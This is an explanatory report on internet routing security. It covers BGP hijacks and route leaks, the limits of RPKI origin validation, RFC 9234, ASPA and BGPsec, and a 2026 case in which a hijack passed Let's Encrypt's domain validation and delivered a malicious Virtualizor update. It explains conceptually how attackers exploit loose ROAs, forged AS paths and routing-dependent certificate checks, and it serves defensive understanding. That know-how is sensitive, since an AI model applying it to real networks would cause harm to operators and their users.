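Suppose AS 50, the home broadband company, drops invalid routes but its provider, AS 30, does not. The retailer announces 198.18.7.0/24 as its own. AS 50 rejects this route and keeps the true one to the /16, with the path "30 20 10", so it sends traffic for the university to AS 30. But AS 30 has accepted the retailer's /24 and sends traffic for those addresses to the retailer. An engineer inspecting AS 50's routers will find only the correct route.

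Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*, found a real case that lasted throughout their two-month study in early 2025. Innove Communications announced a /24 inside SingNet's /16. The carrier SEACOM correctly dropped the false route, but its traffic to SingNet crossed the network of Sparkle, the Italian carrier in the Venezuelan leaks. Sparkle had accepted the /24, so it diverted the traffic to Innove.

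The study found 110 possible incidents of this kind, of which 43 showed no sign of an ordinary engineering cause. More than 40% were visible from only one vantage point, so many others may have gone undetected.

Chen and colleagues also modelled hijacks across the whole internet, choosing the victim, target and hijacker at random. At the March 2025 level of filtering, a hijacker announcing a smaller block had a 14.1% chance of diverting the victim's traffic without the victim receiving the false route. The chance of a hijack that the victim could see was 41.9%, which was 57.5% lower than with no filtering. The total chance of a hijack was therefore 56%, compared with about 99% without filtering. Partial filtering prevents many hijacks, but it hides some of the rest from the victim, and these would have succeeded without filtering too.

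A false route can divert traffic without spreading far. In 2026, Tian and colleagues found Sparkle diverting traffic from a valid IPv6 route, visible in 259 networks, to an invalid route for a smaller block, visible in 55. More than half of the probes still went towards the invalid origin. That origin was the address holder's own provider, so the diversion may well have been innocent, but a hijacker could exploit the same arrangement.

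### What can go wrong inside RPKI?

Filtering gives whoever controls the signed records a way to cut networks off. If a registry withdrew the university's certificate, the university's ROAs would no longer count and its route would become "not found". If the registry then signed a ROA for the same block in another network's name, the university's true route would become "invalid" and many carriers would drop it. Running its own certification authority would not make the university independent, because the registry signs that authority's certificate too. The registries also distribute 91% of the entries that validators extract from ROAs, according to *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (Müller-Brus, Bruder and colleagues, 2025).

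An intruder can get similar power over one holder by stealing a password. On 3 January 2024 someone logged in to Orange España's RIPE NCC account with the password "ripeadmin", which had appeared in a public leak of stolen credentials. The intruder changed the company's RPKI settings, which made many of its genuine routes invalid and disrupted internet service throughout Spain. Madory and Snijders found that one of the routes fell to less than 20% of its possible reach.

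The attack caused an outage only because so many networks reject invalid routes, and a bad record can do more damage as more networks start rejecting them. The intruder did not misdirect traffic or compromise data, as Madory and Snijders (2024) note in *New Milestones in RPKI ROV Adoption*.

Corrections take effect fairly quickly once the holder makes them. In *Measuring propagation time of RPKI validity changes on the dataplane*, Männel timed how long traffic took to recover after a route stopped being invalid. For half of the vantage points, the median was 12 minutes in networks with one provider and 9 minutes in networks with several.

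Repositories can also fail. Müller-Brus and colleagues counted 100 of them in December 2025 and could not retrieve the data they needed from ten. Because signed records expire, a long outage can leave a block with no ROA. Its routes are then classed as "not found" but normally keep working. The result is worse if the block has ROAs for two networks and only one ROA expires, because the remaining ROA still covers the block and makes the other network's routes invalid.

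Of the 90 repositories the researchers could examine, 40 publish at least some of the ROAs for their own servers' addresses. An error in one of those ROAs could make the repository unreachable, and its operator could not then publish the correction.

Attackers can cause such failures deliberately. *Stalloris* (2022) describes "downgrade" attacks, which stop a network's validator from retrieving records. Once the target's routes count as "not found", the network has no protection against a hijack of those addresses.

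Faulty validator software is dangerous because routers cannot check the list they receive. If a validator lost its whole list, the protection would disappear but nobody would be disconnected. Losing only some entries could make genuine routes invalid. Bush recommends that each router take its list from at least two sources. This guards against a crash, but not against a bug if both sources run the same program. Even when everything works, validators update at different times, so two routers in one network may briefly disagree about a route.

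### Why networks accept routes with no record

Networks normally accept routes that RPKI classes as "not found", meaning that no ROA covers the prefix. Almost 60% of prefixes had a ROA in December 2025, so a network that rejected the rest would lose its routes to about 40% of prefixes. Huston and Michaelson (2012) explain in *Route Validation* that while deployment is partial, a missing ROA does not reliably show that a route is invalid, because the holder may not have signed one. James Bensley told the NANOG mailing list in February 2026 that networks were years away from rejecting such routes, since that would require more than 95% of prefixes to have ROAs.

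Even if every network had published records, rejecting routes that no record covers would be risky. If a repository failed, its records would eventually expire, and the networks they cover would be disconnected. A router starting up with an empty list of records would reject every route, including those to the repositories it needs to fill the list.

If networks accept routes that are not found in RPKI, an attacker can remove the protection by blocking the records, as in *Stalloris*. Accepting these routes still seems the better choice, because the attacker must also carry out a hijack, whereas under a stricter policy blocking the records would be enough to cause an outage.

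### A check for mistaken origins

The designers of origin validation expected it to catch mistakes, not to stop a determined attacker. Mohapatra and colleagues describe it as protection against misconfiguration more than "true 'security' in the strong sense", and point out that an attacker can defeat it by forging the origin. Bush also expects it to deal only with accidental announcements.

If address holders had signed accurate ROAs and other networks had used RPKI to filter out invalid routes, they would have rejected the false routes from AS 7007 in 1997 and Pakistan Telecom in 2008. The first incident was an accident and the second began with a deliberate announcement, but that would have made no difference.

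Many of the mistakes RPKI catches are in its own records. The Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* attributes more than 96% of the invalid prefixes in IPv4 routing tables to misconfiguration. For example, a provider may announce a customer's block while the ROA still names the customer's network. The survey probably undercounts attacks, because a hijack may last an hour while an outdated ROA can go unnoticed for months. Filtering invalid routes can make some addresses unreachable, but the effect appears modest. CableLabs (2026) reports that 3.1% of invalid prefixes were unreachable from at least one of the networks tested.

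A route can also cause disruption when its origin is correct. Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues describe a case from 20 May 2025, when a network in the Asia-Pacific region sent out a route with one corrupted field. Some makes of router passed it on, and others reset their connections when they received it. More than 150,000 routing updates followed within ten seconds, and the affected connections included some at Starlink and Disney. Nothing in the incident broke a rule that RPKI checks.

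The routes to Meta that Cloudflare leaked in 2026 correctly listed Meta's network as the origin, so checking the origin would not have caught them either. To detect such a leak, a network needs records of which networks connect to each other, such as ASPA's signed lists of upstream providers.

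## How can networks check a route's path and limit what neighbours pass on?

A network can leak a route or invent most of its AS path without changing anything that route origin validation checks. Both happened on a large scale in 2025 and 2026.

### Two cases in which the origin was genuine

On 1 April 2025 Voxility, a company that shields other networks from floods of attack traffic, passed routes from its peers to its provider, Lumen. Madory, in *Beyond Their Intended Scope*, counted 31,258 leaked routes and found that the leak lasted up to 20 minutes. One route led to the Australian carrier TPG Telecom. The path to it from CENIC, a research network in California, changed as follows:

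| | AS path from CENIC to TPG |
|---|---|
| Before the leak | 2152 3356 6453 7545 7545 7545 7545 |
| During the leak | 2152 3356 3223 7545 |

Lumen (AS 3356) had been using a route from its peer Tata (AS 6453). It switched to the leaked route from Voxility (AS 3223), which was a customer and offered a shorter path. TPG (AS 7545) had lengthened the Tata route by repeating its own AS number in the path, and Madory blames such needless padding for helping the leak spread. GTT, a peer of Lumen, also replaced a padded route to Yahoo with the leaked one.

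Traffic for South Korea, Vietnam and other countries headed for Bucharest. More of it was lost than reached its destination by the detour, probably because a link on the way could not carry the load. Origin validation could not have helped, since Voxility left the origins unchanged and almost none of the routes were for new, smaller address blocks.

In the second case, attackers deliberately diverted traffic meant for China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom between June and October 2026. Mingwei Zhang reconstructed the campaign from public routing archives in BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026).

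From 10 June to 7 July, two networks, AS 402425 and AS 198474, announced 13 /24s from inside the carriers' larger blocks as their own. None of the 13 had a ROA, so origin validation had nothing to compare them with. Half of the announcements lasted five and a half minutes or less.

On 19 July the method changed, and AS 402425 began to appear in paths such as "852 41095 402425 4837". The origin, AS 4837, is China Unicom, which does hold the addresses, but the link between it and AS 402425 is false. The first six blocks contained about 1.44 million addresses, compared with 256 in each of the earlier blocks. On 1 August one snapshot of the routing table contained 1,294 China Mobile prefixes with forged paths. Later snapshots contained between 76 and 225, and the forged paths were gone after 14 October.

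Zhang almost missed this second phase because his first search covered only routes with one of the two networks as their origin. That search suggested the campaign had ended on 7 July, and he concedes that it "was measuring the technique, not the campaign". When he searched for the two networks' numbers anywhere in the path, he found nearly three more months of activity.

### Ordinary filters

The most direct defence is for a provider to keep a list of the prefixes each customer may announce. If AS 30 kept such a list for the retailer, the list would contain the retailer's own addresses but not the university's, so AS 30 would drop the leaked route to the university.

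Providers usually generate these lists from the Internet Routing Registries. A customer registers a set of AS numbers, called an AS-SET, that lists itself and the networks it carries traffic for. Software looks up the prefixes that belong to those networks. SeattleIX, an internet exchange where many networks connect to each other, uses this kind of filter. Just after midnight on 30 October 2025, it dropped a route to 103.99.27.0/24 because the route's origin, AS 150279, was not in the registered set (SeattleIX, 2025).

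Filtering by a list works well for a retailer with a few prefixes but badly for a company with customers worldwide. Voxility's AS-SET expanded to 28,720 networks and about 1.5 million prefixes, which covered most of the address space in the global routing table. If Lumen had filtered by that list, it would still have accepted most of the leak.

The registry entries may also be false. China's internet emergency centre, CNCERT, reported in October 2026 that the attackers had registered false prefixes and a false AS-SET. Any provider that built its filter from those entries would have accepted the hijacked routes.

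A list also doesn't help if the provider is wrong about who its customer is. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes an attacker who used forged identity documents to impersonate the holder of an AS number and get a connection from a multinational provider. The attacker then announced routes with several false origins for a few minutes at a time, as if the routes belonged to networks behind that number.

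Networks also commonly limit how many prefixes a neighbour may announce. If the retailer normally announces five, AS 30 might set the limit at 50 and close the connection when the retailer exceeds it. Closing the connection stops a customer from leaking the whole routing table, but it also cuts off the customer's genuine routes. The limit would not stop the retailer from announcing 13 stolen blocks, because that is too few to exceed it.

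Servillo and colleagues point out that operators set these limits loosely, because a tight limit breaks connections whenever a customer grows. They are most concerned about IPv6, where the holder of a /29, a common allocation size, could announce 524,288 smaller blocks separately. The entire global IPv6 table has only about 219,000 entries.

Carriers can also reject a route from a small network if its path contains another large carrier's number. AS 30 connects directly to AS 20 and would never expect to reach it through the retailer, so it can reject any path from a customer that contains the number 20. The rule needs only a short list of numbers and no registry. It would have caught the Venezuelan leaks, in which CANTV passed routes from one international carrier to another. The other leaked paths went straight from Voxility to TPG and Yahoo, so the rule would have missed them unless Lumen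 had added those companies to its list.

### RFC 9234: marking a route "only to customers"

All these filters depend on each operator writing correct policy. Cloudflare's engineers caused the leak of January 2026 by deleting one line of their policy. RFC 9234, an internet standard, moves the export rule into the protocol, so that routers apply it without a hand-written filter. The standard, *Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE and OPEN Messages* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues), adds to BGP a role for each end of a connection and a mark called "Only to Customer" (OTC). In the example, the role and the mark work as follows.

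1. **Agreeing roles.** When AS 20 and the retailer connect, AS 20's router announces the role "provider" and the retailer's router announces "customer". If the roles do not fit together, for example because both sides have configured "provider", the routers refuse the connection. If one side does not support roles, the connection normally goes ahead anyway, though an operator can choose a strict mode that forbids this.
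2. **Marking the route.** AS 20 sends the university's route to the retailer and attaches the OTC mark with its own number, 20. If AS 20 has not adopted the standard, the retailer's router adds the same mark when the route arrives.
3. **Blocking the leak at its source.** A router must not send a marked route to a provider or a peer. The retailer's router therefore keeps the route from AS 30, even if a technician has removed the export filter.
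4. **Rejecting the leak elsewhere.** Suppose the retailer's router is too old to understand the mark. It passes the mark along unchanged, as BGP routers do with attributes of this type. AS 30 then receives a marked route from a customer, which can only be a leak, and rejects it.

Peers need a slightly different rule, because a peer marks the routes it sends. When AS 20 sends the university's route directly to AS 30, the mark contains AS 20's own number, and AS 30 accepts the route. Any other number would mean that AS 20 was passing on a route it had learned from a provider or another peer, and AS 30 would reject it.

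The standard forbids router makers from letting operators change these rules, so an error like Cloudflare's would not have leaked the routes. The standard would also have stopped the Voxility leak. Madory explains that routes from Voxility's peers would have carried the mark, and Lumen would have rejected them when they came from a customer.

Exchanges can use the mark too. Many run a route server, which relays routes between members so that they do not each need a connection to every other member. Exchanges in Calgary and France have set their route servers to reject routes that arrive with the mark, according to a message by Job Snijders that Laager (2024) quotes. Servillo and colleagues cite an estimate that the mark and a similar label could suppress more than 98% of leaks that travel several hops, if well-connected carriers adopted them.

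RFC 9234 protects against mistakes. Nobody signs the mark, so the retailer could deliberately remove it and then leak the route. The mark also doesn't stop invented routes. If the retailer announces the university's block with the path "40 10", there was no genuine announcement to mark. Some pairs of networks can't use roles on a single connection, because one is the other's provider for some prefixes and its peer for the rest.

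### ASPA: checking a path against lists of providers

With Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), each network uses RPKI to publish a signed list of its upstream providers, and other networks check a route's AS path against those lists. *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure, which was still a draft standard in August 2026.

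The check relies on the shape the export rule gives a path. A route climbs from customer to provider, may cross one link between peers, and then descends from provider to customer. According to Sriram (2023), an engineer at the US standards institute NIST, once a route has gone sideways or down, every later step must go down.

Suppose all five networks have published lists of their providers. The university lists AS 20, the retailer lists AS 20 and AS 30, and the broadband company lists AS 30. The two carriers list AS 0 to declare that they have no providers.

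A network that receives a route from a customer or a peer checks that every step in the path went from a customer to one of its providers. Starting at the origin, it checks whether each network's list of providers includes the next network in the path. The route is invalid if any list omits the next network.

A route from a provider may already have started to descend, so the receiver checks it from both ends. It counts the networks the route passed through while climbing from the origin, and those it passed through while descending to the provider that sent it. Each count includes the highest network at that end, so it is always at least one. If the counts add up to at least the number of networks in the path, the climb and the descent either meet or have just one link between them, which could be a link between peers. If the total is smaller, no permitted pattern of links accounts for the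 whole path.

The table applies these checks to three routes, each involving four networks including the receiver.

| | Order in which the route supposedly travelled | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | University, AS 20, AS 30, broadband company | The broadband company receives "30 20 10". The climb covers 10 and 20, and the descent covers 30. The total is 3, for a path of 3. | Valid |
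| Leaked | University, AS 20, retailer, AS 30 | AS 30 receives "40 20 10" from a customer. The university lists AS 20, but AS 20 does not list the retailer. | Invalid |
| Forged | University, retailer, AS 30, broadband company | The broadband company receives "30 40 10". The climb covers only 10 and the descent only 30. The total is 2, for a path of 3. | Invalid |

The university's list exposes the forgery, and AS 20's list exposes the leak. The retailer's own list affects neither result, so a careless or dishonest network cannot escape the check by publishing no list.

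In the forged case, the broadband company detects the problem only after AS 30 has accepted the route. AS 30 is the company's only provider, so if the company rejects the route, it cannot reach the university. If AS 30 had made the check when it received "40 10" from the retailer, it would have kept its genuine route and passed that on.

Provider lists from the Chinese carriers could have exposed the second phase of the 2026 campaign in the same way. If China Unicom had published a provider list that omitted AS 402425, the next network could have rejected the path. Servillo and colleagues also report an analysis in which deployment by well-placed networks cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%.

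### What ASPA cannot detect

ASPA returns "unknown" when no list contradicts a path but a missing list leaves part of it unconfirmed. As long as many networks have no list, others have to accept unknown routes, just as they accept routes with no ROA. If AS 20 had published no list, the retailer's leak would be "unknown" instead of "invalid".

An attacker can exploit the same gap by including a genuine provider link in a forged path. Suppose AS 80, another customer of AS 30, has no connection to AS 20 or to the university. The university's list contradicts the path "80 10", so AS 80 announces "80 20 10" instead. The link from the university to AS 20 is on the university's list, and AS 20 has no list to contradict the link from AS 20 to AS 80. The forged path is one network longer, but AS 30 may still prefer it because it comes from a customer. The university can do nothing more to prevent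 this, and it remains exposed until its provider publishes a list too.

Some forgeries work even when every network has published ASPA records. Cloudflare's *ASPA* (2026) describes a provider that deceives its own customer. The retailer normally receives "20 10" from AS 20 and the longer "30 20 10" from AS 30. To attract more of the retailer's traffic, AS 30 could announce "30 10", as if it were a peer of the university (AS 10). The climb covers AS 10 and the descent covers AS 30, so their total of 2 matches the length of the path and the route passes the check. ASPA records list providers but not peers, so the retailer cannot tell that the peer link is invented.

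The lists also contain no prefixes. Because AS 20 is a genuine provider of the university, a route with the path "20 10" is valid under ASPA for any address block. AS 20 could announce a small block that the university never announced, though a strict ROA would expose this. It could also keep announcing the whole /16 after the university had withdrawn it, and neither record would reveal that.

Errors in the lists can harm honest networks. IETF's *ASPA-based AS_PATH Verification for BGP* (2026) considers a network that leaves one of its providers off its list. If the retailer omitted AS 30, AS 30 would still accept the retailer's own routes, because a path with only one network has no steps to check. But when AS 30 sent those routes to AS 20 with the path "30 40", AS 20 would reject them because the retailer had not listed AS 30. The retailer might not notice, since its own connection would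 look normal.

### BGPsec: signing each step

BGPsec is an older and more demanding design, in which every network on the path signs the announcement. The university signs a statement that it is sending its route to AS 20. AS 20 then signs what it received along with the number of the next network, and each later network does the same. The receiver checks every signature, using keys that networks publish through RPKI.

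This prevents forgeries that ASPA lets through. AS 30 could not announce "30 10" to the retailer, because it would need a signature from the university naming AS 30 as the next recipient. AS 80 could not produce a signature from AS 20 either.

But a path whose signatures are all valid can still be a leak. When the retailer passes the university's route from AS 20 to AS 30, all three signatures are correct, because the university did send the route to AS 20, AS 20 did send it to the retailer, and the retailer is sending it to AS 30. The signatures prove that the announcement took this path, but not that the retailer was allowed to pass it on. BGPsec would not protect the OTC mark either, since its signatures cover the AS path and not that attribute, so the retailer could remove the mark and leak the route without invalidating any signature.

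Servillo and colleagues describe BGPsec as implemented but "essentially undeployed". The main reason is that a single network without it breaks the chain of signatures. If AS 20 does not support BGPsec, it does not pass on the university's signature, and AS 30 receives an ordinary unsigned route. AS 30 cannot reject unsigned routes while most routes are unsigned, so a forger can leave the signatures out. Modern routers can handle the cryptography, and managing the keys and records is now the greater burden.

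Partial adoption can still help. Servillo and colleagues cite research with 100 operators which found that partial path validation protects well if networks prefer secure routes to short ones, but much less well if they prefer short routes. With ASPA, by contrast, a carrier that checks paths can reject some leaks from its customers even if no other network checks.

### Four separate questions

Whether a route is "secure" depends on four separate questions, and a route can pass the check for one and fail the check for another. Much of the confusion about route security comes from treating the four as a single question.

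| Question | What helps to answer it | Case in which the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who may originate this prefix? | ROAs | Pakistan Telecom announced part of YouTube's address space in 2008. |
| Which path did the announcement take? | BGPsec; ASPA rules out some false paths | AS 402425 invented links to Chinese carriers in 2026. |
| Who may relay the route? | Customer prefix lists, RFC 9234 and ASPA | Voxility passed its peers' routes to Lumen in 2025. |
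| Do networks deliver the data honestly? | None of these | Attackers altered data that they had diverted from Chinese carriers. |

Checking a route's path does not verify delivery, because a route is only a statement about where traffic will go. A network may announce a correct path and then discard the packets, read them or send them another way. This can happen innocently, as it did to SEACOM when its traffic crossed Sparkle's network. Servillo and colleagues call the gap between announced routes and actual forwarding the hardest open technical problem in the field. Proposals to close it, such as FC-BGP and SBAS, remain experimental.

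In the Chinese campaign, the attackers changed the answers to DNS queries, the requests a device makes to look up a website's address. According to CNCERT, they either replaced the address with that of a gambling site or sent the device to a malicious DNS server that did the same. CGTN's *Forged internet 'road signs' send users to gambling sites* (2026) notes that they did not need to infect anyone's device. CNCERT advised network operators to filter out routes containing AS 402425, and advised websites to watch for unexpected changes in routes and DNS answers.

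## How did attackers turn a false route into a valid certificate and a malicious update?

A false route can bring traffic to an impostor's server, but the impostor should still be unable to prove that its server is the real one. Websites and update services prove who they are with a TLS certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name. Browsers warn users when a server lacks a valid certificate. Between 28 and 30 August 2026, attackers used a false route to obtain a valid certificate, then used both to send out a malicious software update.

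The victim was Softaculous, which makes software for web hosting companies. Hosting companies use one of its products, Virtualizor, to manage the virtual servers they rent to customers (Cimpanu, 2026, *BGP hijack targets Virtualizor to deliver malicious updates*). An intruder in one Virtualizor installation may therefore be able to reach the machines of many unrelated businesses.

### The false route

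Softaculous keeps servers at Hetzner, a German hosting company that announces the block 162.55.0.0/16 as AS 24940. On 28 August, a route to a smaller block inside it, 162.55.80.0/24, appeared with the path "6204 62390 24940". AS 62390 is NexonHost, a Romanian hosting company, and AS 6204 is the provider that carried its announcement. The path ends in Hetzner's number, but Hetzner had no part in the announcement. According to the vendor's own report, Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), the 256 addresses in the smaller block included its update service and the site where customers log in and pay.

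Origin validation did not block the false route. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, found that Hetzner's ROA had a maximum length of 24, so a /24 with Hetzner's AS number at the end of the path counted as valid. No genuine route to the same /24 competed with it.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August, 20:57 | The false route appears. |
| 28 August, 21:30 | A certificate for Softaculous's domains enters a public log. |
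| 29 August, about 08:50 | Hetzner announces the same /24 itself, and the diversion stops within minutes. |
| 29 August, after 14:00 | Hetzner withdraws its /24. |
| 29 August, 19:55 | The false route returns. |
| 30 August, about 05:45 | Hetzner announces the /24 again, and the false route disappears. |

Virtualizor used 368 RIPE NCC vantage points to measure how far the route spread. When it was spreading, about 72% of them sent traffic for the block towards NexonHost, and all 368 did so at some point. But the route kept disappearing and returning, and some carriers' routers automatically suppress routes that do this. The average over the 33 hours was 28%, equivalent to about 13 hours at the 72% peak. Hetzner's own /24 later reached as many as 363 vantage points, so filters somewhere had held the false route back a little.

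An installation received the malicious update only if it checked for updates while its traffic was being diverted. Virtualizor believes this happened to "a handful of servers", but it cannot list them because the requests went to the attacker's machine and don't appear in Virtualizor's logs. One hosting company, AlbaHost, found the changes on 5 of its 34 machines, according to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware*. Since this one customer had five affected machines, the total may be higher than Virtualizor believes.

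Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Madory thinks the route probably originated at NexonHost, through either a break-in or a customer who exploited gaps in its security. Ipregistry points out that the route came back with an identical path a few hours after Hetzner withdrew its own, which suggests that someone was watching.

### How an authority tests control of a domain

An applicant for a certificate has to show that it controls the domain. *Multi-Perspective Validation Improves Domain Validation Security* (Aas, McCarney and Shoemaker, 2020) describes the usual test. The certificate authority asks the applicant to put a particular file or token in a set place on the website or in the domain's DNS records, then looks for it there. Someone who cannot change the site or its records should fail.

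The authority looks for the token by sending a request to the website across the internet, like any other visitor. If a hijacker has diverted the route, the request reaches the hijacker's server, which can pass the test by returning the token because the test checks only the response from that address.

In 2018, researchers demonstrated the weakness by obtaining false certificates from all five leading authorities in real test attacks (*Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP*). They also examined the domains behind 1.8 million certificates and found that nearly three-quarters of those domains were exposed to such hijacks. The results helped persuade Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, to repeat its test of domain control from several places. Let's Encrypt began doing this in 2020, and industry rules now require every authority to do the same.

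Criminals also used this method in 2022, when they hijacked a route, obtained a certificate and served a malicious script over a properly encrypted connection to users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. In the same year a hijack hit Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service hosted by Amazon. Amazon's ROAs at the time allowed several origins and any block size from a /10 to a /24. Madory writes that this limited what origin validation could do. The Softaculous attackers exploited both a loose ROA and a test of control that depended on routing.

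An attacker only needs to hijack the route when a service has no certificate to check. In November 2026, a hijack diverted Bitcoin miners' computing power to an impostor of their mining pool. Thompson (2026) reports in *BGP Attack Diverted 1.9 EH/s of Bitcoin Mining Power* that the case exposed the risks of Stratum V1, an older mining protocol that does not authenticate the connection.

### Five locations and one answer

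At the time of the Softaculous attack, Let's Encrypt sent five requests for each test, one from its main data centre and four from remote locations. The main data centre and a quorum of the remote locations had to receive the right answer. The industry rule, *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*, allows an authority with two to five remote locations to ignore one that disagrees, and an authority with six or more to ignore two.

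Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples, AS 40, asks for a certificate for the university's website, whose address is in 198.18.7.0/24. The authority's main data centre and two remote locations reach the university through AS 30, and the other two remote locations reach it through AS 20. The university has a loose ROA. The retailer can forge a route to the university's whole /16 or to the /24 alone, with the path "40 10" in either case.

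| Forged route | Main data centre | Remote locations behind AS 30 | Remote locations behind AS 20 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The /16 | Reaches the retailer | Both reach the retailer | Both reach the university and find no token | Refuse, because two disagree |
| The /24 | Reaches the retailer | Both reach the retailer | Both reach the retailer | Issue |

Only AS 30 chooses the forged /16, so some locations still reach the real site, and the disagreement exposes the hijack. No other route competes with the forged /24, so all five requests go to the same false destination, and the authority receives five matching answers.

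A hijack can pass the test without reaching all five locations. If each location had independently had a 72% chance of following the false route, the hijack would have had a 0.72 × (0.72⁴ + 4 × 0.72³ × 0.28), or about 49%, chance of passing. Real locations are probably less independent, since they tend to sit in well-connected networks that receive the same routes.

More locations would not necessarily help. Let's Encrypt (2026) announced two more remote locations in October, ahead of a rule that takes effect on 15 December. It planned to start using them on 10 November, according to *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (Newsroom America, 2026). With six remote locations and two permitted disagreements, the same calculation puts the attacker's chance of success at 56% instead of 49%, because a third of the remote locations can now disagree, up from a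 quarter. Against a hijack that reaches only 30% of the internet, the chance drops from 2.5% to 2.1%. Extra locations help against local hijacks. The requirement that they be at least 500 kilometres away, described by the Swiss authority SwissSign, also helps against local hijacks, but not against a route that most of the world has accepted.

The explanation of how the Softaculous attackers passed the test is partly inference. Virtualizor states that the hijack diverted the authority's requests, and the certificate is in the public record. But *The route hijack RPKI called valid*, an analysis by the Spanish network company Everywan, notes that the vendor does not explain how the attackers passed a check run from several places. Madory infers from the route's global spread that it gave them the whole quorum.

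The timing fits this explanation. Every ten minutes, Virtualizor counted how many of 368 vantage points were following the false route. The count was 214 at 21:30 on 28 August, when the certificate entered the log, but only one at both 21:20 and 21:40. Virtualizor warns that isolated readings like this are unreliable while a route is unstable, so the match is suggestive at best.

### What would have broken the chain?

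NexonHost's provider had the first opportunity to stop the false route. A filter that accepted only the prefixes NexonHost was entitled to announce would have excluded Hetzner's and blocked the route there. Ipregistry concludes that either the provider had no such filter or the attacker got around it.

A strict ROA, authorizing only the /16, would have made the forged /24 invalid. The attacker could then have forged the whole /16, but that route would have had to compete with Hetzner's. Herdes (2026), on RIPE's routing mailing list, thought the hijack would have been much less effective. Chariton (2026), on the same list, was "almost certain" that Let's Encrypt would have refused the certificate, and Madory agrees. Chariton adds that a hijacker of the /16 would have to handle traffic for 65,536 addresses, and that far more people would notice.

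These are predictions, and partial filtering still lets many such hijacks succeed. The outcome here depends on whether the authority's own locations are in networks that drop invalid routes. The industry rule addresses this by having remote locations rely on networks that take measures against routing incidents. Chariton's confidence therefore seems reasonable, though nobody can rerun the attack to check.

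A strict ROA would also have limited Hetzner's response, as it would have limited YouTube's in 2008. Everywan points out that the /24 Hetzner used to stop the diversion was valid only because the ROA was loose. Judging by Männel's measurements, signing a new ROA first would have added about ten minutes for many networks, a short delay compared with the twelve hours Hetzner took to respond. But it requires having someone on duty at any hour who can change the ROA. Hetzner's ROA had allowed blocks down to /24 since at least March 2021. On 2 September, three days after the attack ended, the maximum length became 16. Hetzner has not explained the change.

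Provider authorisation (ASPA) would have targeted the forged path instead. If Hetzner had published a list of its providers, NexonHost would not have been on it, and any network that received the route from a customer and checked its path against the list would have rejected the route. Ipregistry cites a 2 September count in which only 2.89% of networks had published such a list. Hetzner had not published one, and few networks were checking paths.

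Monitoring could have shortened the attack but would have had to be very fast to prevent it. Madory argues that Hetzner should have received an alert when a new /24 of its own appeared that almost every network could reach only through a small hosting company. But the certificate existed 33 minutes after the false route first appeared, less than half the time YouTube needed to respond in 2008. Even a Hetzner engineer who responded promptly might have acted too late to stop the certificate from being issued, though early enough to protect most of the servers that checked for updates later that night. Hetzner could have avoided the second wave more easily by leaving in place the remedy it had already found.

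Softaculous could also have monitored the public logs where certificate authorities record new certificates. This certificate covered 26 of the company's domain names. With an alert that evening, Softaculous would have known that someone was impersonating it about eleven hours before anyone independently confirmed the interception. The authority has since revoked the certificate, but revocation doesn't help servers that have already installed the update.

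In another case, investigators used such logs in October 2026 to identify 32 unauthorised certificates that followed hijacks of the country domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers* that Google said the certificates were for major services.

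Signed updates would have been the last and most reliable defence. The software maker signs each update with a private key, and the installed program checks the signature with a public key it already has. An attacker who controls the route and holds a valid certificate still cannot produce the signature. Virtualizor admits that its products "did not yet cryptographically verify update packages", so the program accepted whatever arrived over a valid encrypted connection. The company is now adding signatures to all its packages, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious Virtualizor Update Served via BGP Hijacking* (2026).

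Unless the attacker had also stolen the signing key, signatures would have stopped the malicious update even if every other defence had failed. They would not have protected customers who typed a password into the impostor's copy of the billing site, for whom the certificate was the final check.

### Checks that rest on the same assumption

Several layers of protection were supposed to keep Softaculous's customers safe. Origin validation checked the route, five locations checked control of the domain, and the certificate identified the server. If three checks fail independently, each in one attack in a hundred, all three will fail together in one attack in a million. But if they all depend on one assumption that is false in one attack in a hundred, they can all fail in that attack.

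When the certificate authority tested control of the domain, it assumed that traffic for Hetzner's addresses went to Hetzner, and the update program relied on the authority. The five test locations were in different places and on different networks, but they all depended on the same global routing system. Origin validation should have protected that system, but it compared the ROA with an origin AS number that the attacker had supplied. A signed update would have depended on a key that customers already held, and a false route could not have changed that key.

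The country-domain hijacks followed the same pattern, but the attackers interfered with DNS instead of routing. When DNS returns false answers for a whole country domain, a certificate authority can check from any number of places and receive the same false address, even if every route is correct.

Sometimes the shared assumption is about a person's identity, and it is made before any route exists. In a case APNIC published in March 2026, an attacker used forged documents to get a connection from a multinational provider. The investigation began when a user's emails left the server normally but never arrived. Investigators at LACNIC, the Latin American registry, found that unauthorised networks had announced part of LACNIC's own address space in three bursts in July 2025, lasting about 20, 15 and 5 minutes.

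The attacker had impersonated a small internet provider in Indonesia, using the forged papers and a domain name that resembled the company's own. The multinational provider had enabled the connection without verifying the applicant's corporate identity or its ownership of the domain. Because the trail led to the Indonesian company's AS number, the speakers who presented the case at first suspected the company, and they later apologised to it.

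APNIC describes this as a failure at enrolment, when a provider accepts a new customer. The attacker did not break RPKI. Loose maximum lengths and patchy filtering helped the false routes spread, and APNIC expects ASPA would have made the attack far harder. Either of two ASPA provider lists could have exposed the path. The Indonesian company's list would have omitted the multinational provider, and the list for the network named as the origin would have omitted the Indonesian company.

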